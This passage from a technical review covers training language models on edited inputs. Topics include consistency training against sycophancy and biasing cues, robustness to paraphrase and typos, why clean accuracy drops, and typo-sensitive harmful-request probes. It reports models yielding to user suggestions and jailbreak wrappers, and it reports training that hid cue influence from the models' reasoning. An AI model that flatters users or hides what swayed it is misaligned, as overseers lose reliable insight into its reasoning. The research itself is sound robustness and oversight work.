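| User suggests an answer (in training) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Model must explain a wrong answer put in its mouth | 33% | 32% | 25% |
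| Earlier example has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Black square marks the right answer in the examples, then a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Bets that turned out as expected in the examples, but not in the question | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Order of the two options | 51% | 48% | 49% |
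| Average of the eight held-out cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

The average fell by 16 points. The control accounts for five of these, and the other 11 are real carry-over. Robustness extended to cues that look nothing like a suggestion, such as the black squares. It did not extend to the order of the options, where, as Chua and colleagues point out, the prompt contains no extra text for the model to learn to ignore. It extended only weakly to arguments, perhaps because the model copies their faulty steps instead of just adopting the answer they support.

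Chua and colleagues varied a single cue, using 64 wordings of the suggestion and placing it at different points in the prompt. This left 63% of the original bias on held-out cues. A single wording left 80%, and the control left 88%, so about two thirds of the improvement over the control came from the extra variety.

Training the model to disregard a user's hint did not make its answers any more consistent when the question was reworded. The researchers asked each question in ten paraphrases and measured the spread of the answers in bits, where ten identical answers score 0 and an even split between two answers scores 1. The model scored 1.01 before training and 1.10 after, the same as the control.

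Later studies of the method give less clear evidence about edits held out of training. Irpan and colleagues tested sycophancy with the same kind of suggestion they had trained on. Their jailbreak test included new wrappers (text placed around a harmful request to get it answered). On one set of requests, the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but these rates combine results for new wrappers and wrappers used in training.

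In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a held-out test on two newer models. They trained the models on arguments for a wrong answer, then tested them on five other cues with much harder questions. The 2024 method reduced the average effect of the held-out cues on Llama-3.1-8B but not on GPT-OSS-20B, mainly because GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to defend a wrong answer attributed to it. That cue was the only one spread over two turns of conversation.

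Training also made both models less likely to mention a cue in their reasoning, even on questions where the cue had changed their answer, and this effect carried over to held-out cues. It probably arose because the target text was written without the cue, so training penalised any mention of it. As a result, the reasoning reveals less about what influenced the model.

Imran and colleagues therefore propose rewarding only the final answers. Their method samples 128 responses with the cue and 128 without. If $p$ is the share of cued responses that follow the cue, $p_0$ the share of uncued responses that happen to give the same answer, and $T$ is 1 for a response that follows the cue and 0 otherwise, the reward is

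$$r=-(p-p_0)(T-p).$$

With $p=0.4$ and $p_0=0.05$, a response that follows the cue gets −0.21 and one that doesn't gets 0.14, whatever the reasoning contains. This method reduced the average effect of held-out cues on both models, without making either significantly less likely to mention them. However, both models answered less than a quarter of the test questions correctly even without cues. Models may be easy to sway when they are guessing, as people are, so the results might differ on questions they can answer.

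### General robustness or the generator's traces

The conflicting results partly reflect how varied the training edits were. Reward models that Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases became more robust to other edits, while Jia and Liang's question-answering model failed when the distractors appeared in a new position and used new fake answers. A model can handle distractors that always come last by ignoring the last sentence, but no single shortcut handles every paraphrase, because a paraphrase can change almost any word in a sentence. Chua and colleagues' results with 64 wordings and Joshi and He's experiment with additional edit types also suggest that variety matters.

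Robustness also seems more likely to carry over when the new edit does harm for the same reason as the edit used in training. A suggestion and a mislabelled example both show the model a wrong answer, while a reordered list of options and a paraphrase do not. If so, training on typos should help with other edits that break up tokens but do little for changes of tense. The character-level results for StarCoder-1B fit this prediction only loosely, and the numbers are too small to settle the question.

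Searching for harder edits might also help robustness carry over, but there is little evidence for this. In *Generalizing Large Language Model Usability Across Resource-Constrained* (2025), a model trained on adversarial rewrites had a precision of 0.391 on random edits, and one trained on random edits had 0.384 on adversarial rewrites. A model trained without edited data scored 0.383 on a combination of both, so the gain was small in either direction.

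A team can check for generator traces by making the same type of edit in a second way, for instance with paraphrases from a different language model or misspellings collected from users. If accuracy drops, the model has learned traces of the first generator. Applying each edit type equally often to every label also helps. If a verifier rejects more paraphrases of negative reviews than of positive ones, the surviving paraphrases are mostly positive, and the paraphrasing model's phrasing becomes a clue to the label. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a classifier could learn such a clue from a few examples.

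### Stronger models

In the few direct comparisons, better models gained less from edited data. Joshi and He tested models trained with counterfactual data on examples from other sources. BERT's accuracy went from 59.7% to 60.2%, a change within the margin of error, while the stronger RoBERTa's fell from 73.8% to 70.0%. DeepSeek-Coder, the best of the code models, also lost the most. A stronger model has probably already learned more useful features, so training on narrow data can disrupt more of them. Two cases are weak evidence of a trend, though, and all of these models are small.

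Strength has not removed the sensitivity itself. Romanou and colleagues measured these drops in accuracy, in points, under the most damaging variant in each category:

| Model | Word edits | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
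| Qwen-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |

From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the loss from padding fell by half or more, while the loss from typos and misplaced spaces fell by only about two points. Paraphrases did almost no harm except to GPT-5. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewrites may be easier than the originals because they standardise the language. Paraphrases written by people could be harder.

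Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, report much worse results. They generated about 20 rewordings of each benchmark problem and calculated a worst-case score, which counts a problem as correct only if the model solved the original and every rewording. On grade-school arithmetic, GPT-OSS-20B scored 94.8% on the original problems and 38.0% in the worst case. Mistral-7B fell from 48.4% to 2.8%.

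Scoring each problem by its worst result over 20 rewordings makes a small failure rate look large. If each rewording independently broke 4.4% of GPT-OSS-20B's correct answers, about 60% of those answers would fail at least once, which is what happened. The real average could be higher, since failures tend to cluster on certain problems, but a user who asks once faces the average, not the worst case. Mistakes in checking the rewordings also add up. If the verifying model wrongly passed 2% of them, a third of the problems would include at least one faulty version. In Thakur and colleagues' example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a string of questions. The shortened version they print contains none of the measurements, and the model "failed" by answering that it lacked information. When they used other models to write, verify and grade the rewordings, the average loss fell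 from 45.9 points to between 34 and 36.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that models do not become less sensitive to wording as they improve, because strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. Much of this imbalance arises because a model that starts at 95% can gain at most five points. A fairer comparison is the share of correct answers that stay correct under every rewording. On the arithmetic problems, this share was 40% for GPT-OSS-20B and 6% for Mistral-7B, so the stronger model was much more consistent. On MMLU the difference was small, at 29% and 26% respectively.

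Averages can hide a model's sensitivity to edits. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests which of two things models choose to protect, such as an unframed watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Rewording 262 of the prompts did not reliably shift the choices of four models. However, this was measured by the overall rate of each choice, which would stay the same if equal numbers of answers had switched in each direction.

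## What happens to accuracy on clean inputs

Training on edited copies lowers accuracy on ordinary text in some studies but not in others. The reward models that Wu and colleagues trained with a consistency penalty lost up to 5.7 points on clean inputs, and Liu and colleagues' code models lost about one point. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, adding typing noise to half of the training items did not reduce clean accuracy.

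### Causes of a loss

The table lists five possible causes. Several can operate at once.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the copies | People who read only the edited text disagree with its label, and removing those copies restores clean accuracy |
| Less weight on clean examples | The loss disappears when the team keeps every clean example and trains on each as often as before |
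| Limited capacity | The model can no longer fit its own clean training examples, but a larger model can |
| Discarded cues that were useful | New mistakes cluster on inputs where the cue was the main evidence |
| Too little data | The loss shrinks as the team adds labelled examples, although the labels are right and the model fits them |

Wrong labels are the first thing to check, because people can find them by reading a sample. Abad Rocamora and colleagues recovered most of the clean accuracy they had lost by barring typos that spelled another English word. Mistakes in the original labels also matter, because every copy of a mislabelled example repeats the mistake. In *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise*, Zheng and Teng (2026) derive bounds suggesting that augmenting mislabelled data makes training less stable and the model worse on new data.

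Computing the ordinary loss on the originals alone keeps perturbed copies from taking weight away from clean examples. In *Virtual Data Augmentation*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this, using the copies only in a consistency penalty. The copies existed only as embeddings, made by replacing each word's embedding with a noisy blend of the embeddings of possible substitutes. Across five models and four datasets, clean accuracy rose in 15 of the 20 comparisons, stayed level in two and fell in three. The largest fall was half a point, for RoBERTa on restaurant reviews, where accuracy under attack rose from 50.0% to 64.3%.

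Limited capacity is often a poor explanation for lower accuracy on clean inputs, though it is a popular one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that large neural networks can fit even images with random labels, so they should have room for a few edited copies. Limited capacity is a more plausible explanation for very small models such as ELECTRA-small, although a shortage of data could also explain the result in that experiment.

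Poor training settings can also reduce clean accuracy for reasons that have little to do with the edits. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), fine-tuning the last four layers of a trained model on pairs of clean and misspelled text reduced its accuracy on ordinary tasks to almost zero. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the model kept its clean accuracy, but its accuracy on misspelled film reviews rose by only 5 to 8 points.

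### How correct labels can raise clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that adding perturbed copies with correct labels can make a model worse on clean inputs, even when a perfect model exists and the training data contain no errors. This seems surprising because the copies correctly show the model that a certain change doesn't affect the answer.

For example, suppose a model multiplies each of three features by a weight and adds the results, and the true weights are 1, 0 and 1. The only training example has the features (0, 0, 1), so its correct answer is 1. It gives no information about the first two weights, so infinitely many models fit it perfectly. Raghunathan and colleagues assume that training picks the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is (0, 0, 1). Only the first weight is wrong.

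Adding 1 to each of the first two features and subtracting 1 from the third never changes the correct label, because the output under the true weights changes by $1+0-1=0$. Applying this edit to the training example produces the copy (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is still 1. Fitting the copy requires the first two weights to add up to 1, and the smallest such pair is (0.5, 0.5).

The true pair is (1, 0), so the first weight has improved and the second has got worse. How much each mistake matters depends on how much the feature varies among ordinary inputs. If the features are uncorrelated and average zero, and the first two have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the clean error is

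$$\lambda_1(\hat\theta_1-1)^2+\lambda_2\hat\theta_2^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ are the fitted weights. With variances of 1 and 7, the error before adding the copy is $1\times1+7\times0=1$. Afterwards it is $1\times0.25+7\times0.25=2$, so a correctly labelled copy has doubled the clean error.

The copy fixes the sum of the first two features' weights at 1 but doesn't determine how to divide it between them. The preference for small weights divides it equally, so the second feature, which is irrelevant and varies a great deal, gets a weight of 0.5. In this example the copy increases the error whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. If both variances were 1, it would reduce the error from 1 to 0.5.

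Raghunathan and colleagues give a general formula for the change. Let $v$ be the part of the missing weights that the copies recover and $w$ the part that is still missing. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features, which in the example simply holds the variances. The fall in clean error is

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v.$$

The first term is never negative and measures the benefit of the copies. The second term can be negative when fitting the copies creates mistakes in directions that strongly affect accuracy on clean inputs. In the example, $v=(0.5,0.5)$ and $w=(0.5,-0.5)$, so the terms are 2 and −3, and the error rises by 1.

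The error therefore can't rise if the originals and copies together determine every weight, because $w$ is then zero. This is why more data shrinks the effect. Suppose the team adds one more ordinary example, with the features (0, 1, 0) and the correct answer 0. This example fixes the second weight at 0, so the model can fit the copy only if the first weight is 1. The copy, which raised the clean error before, now lowers it from 1 to 0.

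In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, adversarial training likewise reduced clean accuracy less as the number of labelled images grew. Raghunathan and colleagues take this as evidence against two older explanations, that no model can be both accurate and robust or that the network is too limited to represent one. If either were correct, the loss would persist even with unlimited data. However, they cite a proof that more data doesn't remove the trade-off when edits are large enough to change the true answer, which in the terms used for text makes the labels wrong.

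The theory applies to language models only loosely, because it covers linear models without noise and because fine-tuning starts from weights that already encode a great deal about language, not from zero. But later theory also finds that augmentation can do harm even when the labels are correct. *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) finds that whether augmentation helps or harms linear models depends on how it interacts with the covariance of the data. *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) extends exact error calculations to augmented copies that, like text with typos, don't preserve the data distribution, and finds effects that can oppose each other.

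### Self-training on unlabelled data

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy is robust self-training, which several papers had proposed in 2019 to make models more robust. An ordinary model trains on the labelled examples, then labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs. A new model trains on both sets and their edited copies, learning to give the same answer before and after an edit and to stay close to the ordinary model's answers on the unedited inputs.

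In the small example, the ordinary model's first two weights are (0, 0), and fitting the copy still requires two weights that add up to 1. Of these pairs, self-training picks the one that changes the ordinary model's predictions least. With variances taken from the unlabelled inputs, this means minimising $\theta_1^2+7\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. The solution is (7/8, 1/8). The first feature now gets most of the weight because weight on the second would change the predictions much more.

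| Training | First two weights | Error on clean inputs | Error on edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| With the edited copy | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-training | 7/8 and 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The middle row is an extreme example of how the gap in error between clean and edited inputs can mislead. Training on the copy eliminated the gap without reducing the error on either kind of input.

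For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the self-trained model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's, and that its worst-case error on edited inputs is equally low. The results for real networks are good but fall short of that guarantee. On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled images and attacks that change every pixel slightly:

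| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, and self-training recovered 4.5 of them. Some of that recovery came from having more images, which also helped the ordinary model. The robust model was still 4.6 points less accurate than the ordinary model that used the same images. Adversarial training on small rotations and shifts instead raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and self-training raised it to 95.8%.

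*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why labels from an imperfect model can help, using a problem in which the correct answers form a staircase. A model trained on a few points draws a straight line through them, which is nearly right everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of the points forces the curve to be flat around each one, and it then bends away from the correct answers elsewhere. Fixing this takes more inputs but no new human labels, because the straight line already gives decent labels for new points.

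This suits text, since a company that runs a chatbot usually has far more messages than labels. However, the new model may inherit the ordinary model's mistakes, including any shortcuts it has learned. Irpan and colleagues used a similar idea to reduce sycophancy, training a model to match its own answers on clean inputs. *EchoDistill* (2026) applies the idea to models that process sound. Training on noisy recordings, with the model's outputs for the clean recordings as a guide, raised accuracy from 59.3% to 62.9% on noisy recordings and from 76.6% to 77.6% on clean ones. Control models trained on noisy recordings without this guide improved less.

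Some theory also supports penalising disagreement instead of adding labelled copies. *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (2022) proves that in linear regression with label-preserving copies, a consistency penalty uses a limited dataset more efficiently. The reward model results are a reason not to rely on this proof.

### Word substitutes in cyberbullying detection

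Emmery, Kádár and colleagues (2022), in *Cyberbullying Classifiers are Sensitive to Model-Agnostic Perturbations*, give an early measurement of how much accuracy augmentation loses on clean text. They trained BERT to detect bullying in posts from five collections, including Ask.fm, Twitter and YouTube. To choose which words to edit, they used a separate classifier trained on a sixth collection and deleted each word in turn to see how much it contributed to a prediction of bullying. Language models then proposed replacements for the most important words, giving up to five new versions of each bullying post, with edits chosen independently of the classifier under test.

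Augmenting with substitutes from BERT lowered the F1 score on clean posts from 0.563 to 0.538. F1 combines the share of bullying posts that the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The drop is small but probably real, as it is nearly twice the typical variation between the five training runs. But the classifier caught more of the bullying posts edited by other methods, with the share rising by an average of 16 points from about 40%.

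At least two of the five causes could explain it. Some substitutes were poor. Emmery and colleagues found antonyms and nonsense among the lower-ranked ones, and one program turned "I don't get why people like u" into "I don't get why you love u", which is hardly bullying but was still labeled as bullying. The copies also changed the balance of the training set. Only bullying posts were copied, so their share rose from 6% to 28%, which could make a classifier too likely to label posts as bullying.

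The changed balance may well explain part of the lost accuracy on clean posts. Training on exact duplicates of the bullying posts would have shown how much. The balance can't explain most of the gain on edited posts, because a simpler method that inserts, deletes and swaps words at random added a similar number of bullying posts but barely helped with the other programs' substitutes.

### Topic words in biomedical articles

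Accuracy on clean inputs can stay almost unchanged when the edits remove information that the task shouldn't need. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that labels medical articles by type, such as randomised trial or case report. The type depends on how the researchers did the study, so the disease or drug should usually be irrelevant. Yet the model failed to recognise a randomised trial of two eye anaesthetics whose summary contained the words "prospective randomized study".

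To test for this weakness, they used a medical thesaurus to replace every disease, drug, gene, body part and place name with another of the same kind. For example, "colorectal cancer" became a form of bladder cancer. They also deleted, inserted and swapped random words. For training, they instead replaced each of these names in half of the articles with a marker that gave only its category, such as "disorder". A second training method added a small classifier that predicted an article's topic from the main model's internal representation, and trained the main model to make this prediction fail.

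| Training | F1, clean | F1, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Masked terms | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| Topic classifier | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 |

Masking produced nearly all of the gain on edited articles, and neither method lowered the score on clean ones. Ming and colleagues report that all three new models were significantly better than the original on clean articles, but they treated 1,000 resamples of the same articles as independent evidence, which would make almost any difference significant. It is safer to conclude that the new models were no worse overall.

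The model's behaviour also changed, although its F1 score stayed level. With both methods, the share of true labels that the model found rose from 65.8% to 69.1%, while the share of its labels that were correct fell from 67.7% to 65.2%. This change might suit someone compiling a medical review, because missing a trial can be worse than reading an extra article, but it might not suit a library that publishes the labels without checking them.

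When Ming and colleagues masked the terms in every training article, the clean score dropped to 0.661, and the edited score was 0.591, lower than with half masked. They attribute the drop to the loss of informative cues, but it could also come from training without any clean examples. Masking the test articles as well would help separate the two explanations. If the score recovered, that would suggest the model had struggled with unfamiliar text, and if it stayed low, that would suggest the masked terms had been informative.

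Individual errors are better evidence that the model has discarded cues. The model recognised the anaesthetics trial after training with the topic classifier alone. After training with both methods, it missed a randomised trial on pigs that the original model had correctly labelled as veterinary. "Pigs" looks like a topic word, but here it determines the right label. Similarly, a phrase such as "a 45-year-old man" suggests a report on a single patient. A team that finds many such errors should exempt those words from masking, whatever the average score.

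### Probes trained on ordinary typing slips

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations, for example to detect harmful requests before the model answers. It takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, found that a probe that reads activations at a single position is sensitive to ordinary typos near that position.

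The team trained a linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B on 168,440 messages from 29 public datasets, using cross-validation to keep training and test messages apart. They then retrained it on messages with random combinations of typos and changes to capitalization and punctuation. The table gives the share of harmful messages that each probe caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of harmless ones.

| Probe | Clean messages | Edited messages |
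|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Trained on edited messages | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Reads after a short added text | 99.3% | 98.7% |

Training on edited messages recovered about 70% of the lost performance and left performance on clean messages essentially unchanged. The theory suggests that clean performance held up because the data left the edited copies little room to push any weight in the wrong direction. A linear probe on this model has only a few thousand weights, and each training run used about 135,000 messages, which probably determine nearly all of the weights. Typos also seldom change whether a request is harmful, so few copies are mislabeled.

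The better remedy, in the last row, is to read the activations at a later position. A typo's effect on the activations fades within about ten tokens, so David and colleagues add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message and read the activations at the end of that text. They then discard the text so that it doesn't affect the model's answer. The probe has to be retrained for the new position, but nobody has to predict which mistakes users will make.

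The method adds 30 tokens per message and a few megabytes of memory. It took under 4 milliseconds longer for a single message and 71 to 135 milliseconds longer for a batch of 32. These results come from one language model, though the fading effect also appeared in two others.

### Stopping at the decision boundary

How far an edit goes also affects accuracy on clean inputs. A classifier's decision boundary separates inputs that it labels differently. A successful adversarial search always ends just across the boundary, because it stops when the label changes. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of stopping one step earlier by taking adversarial versions of film reviews and restoring the last word that the search had changed. This moved each review back to the correct side of the boundary.

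In the first experiment, BERT was trained only on edited reviews. Its clean accuracy was about 15% when the reviews had crossed the boundary and about 93% when the last word was restored, which was as good as training on the originals. Capacity can't explain the difference, because both models fitted their training data almost perfectly.

With two labels, 15% accuracy is far worse than guessing, so the first model had learned something close to the opposite of the right rule. This fits how the search works. Every review that crossed the boundary had enough negative-looking wording to make the original classifier call a positive review negative, or enough positive-looking wording to do the reverse. A new model that sees only such reviews learns to associate negative-looking wording with a positive label. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, if the last swap really did reverse the verdict.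 Human ratings of both versions would show how often that happened.

In practice a team would mix the edited reviews with the originals, and then the difference is much smaller:

| Edited copies added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean, with embedding noise | Under attack, with embedding noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 38.5% | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Across the boundary | 92.2% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 51.5% |
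| Last word restored | 92.7% | 44.4% | 92.7% | 53.8% |

The test set has 872 sentences, so the half-point difference in the first column is about four sentences. The 1.8-point difference with embedding noise is about 16 sentences, which is more persuasive but still comes from one small test. On the longer IMDB reviews, copies that crossed the boundary did not reduce clean accuracy. Restoring the last word is an easy precaution, since it needs no extra search and also gave better accuracy under attack. Zhu, Gu and colleagues made the copies only once, which is a weakness because the boundary moves during training and a copy that started on the correct side may not stay there.

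*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined CIFAR-10 images that lie near the decision boundary before any editing, identified as those that an attack at a tenth of the usual strength could flip. Weakening the training edits for these images hardly affected robustness and, at the right strength, improved clean accuracy. Weakening them for all the other images destroyed much of the robustness. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether images near the boundary deserve more emphasis in training or less, and this result favours less. A text version might make fewer edits to reviews that are already ambiguous, such as "not bad, I suppose", where a small edit can change the verdict.

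### A real loss or a lost shortcut

A model that scores lower on clean inputs isn't always worse. If a benchmark contains a misleading cue, a model that stops using the cue will score lower on the benchmark and may do better elsewhere. Wu and colleagues made this argument about reward models that had learned to recognise an answer format.

Suppose a cue agrees with the correct label in 80% of a hypothetical benchmark's examples. One model relies on the cue and is right 95% of the time when the cue agrees with the label and 60% of the time when it doesn't. A second model, trained on edited copies, ignores the cue and is right 85% of the time in both cases.

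| How often the cue agrees with the label | Model that uses the cue | Model that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the benchmark | 88% | 85% |
| 50%, so the cue is useless | 77.5% | 85% |

The second model loses three points on the benchmark and gains 7.5 points on inputs where the cue is useless. But if the cue also agrees with the label in 80% of real inputs, the three-point loss is real. The two models are equally accurate when the cue agrees with the label about 71% of the time. Whether the cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the inputs the model will be used on, and can't be determined from the benchmark score.

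The most direct way to interpret a drop in clean accuracy is to test the model on clean data from a new source. If accuracy falls on the original benchmark but rises on the new data, the model has probably stopped using a shortcut. If it falls on both, the model has probably become worse at the task. Without a new source, a team can split the benchmark by whether the suspected cue agrees with the label. A model that has stopped using the shortcut should lose accuracy only where the cue agrees and gain accuracy where it doesn't.

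Accuracy on a familiar benchmark can overstate how well a probe works on other datasets, even when the messages are unedited. The ordinary probe caught 97.4% of harmful messages when its training data included other messages from the same datasets. David and colleagues also tested it on datasets left out of training. On the seven that contained both harmful and harmless messages, it caught 38.9% of the harmful ones, and reading after the added text raised this to 47.2%. A change of a tenth of a point on the familiar test is unimportant compared with the drop on new datasets.

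High clean accuracy also gives little indication of how well a model handles edits. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 41 models identify what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest clean accuracy, at 71.8%, but it lost nearly nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did.

A team can misuse the argument about shortcuts to excuse any loss of clean accuracy. The team should be able to name the cue, show that the original model used it, and explain why it won't hold when the model is deployed. The argument would fail for the pig trial, because the animal in a veterinary study is legitimate evidence wherever the article comes from.
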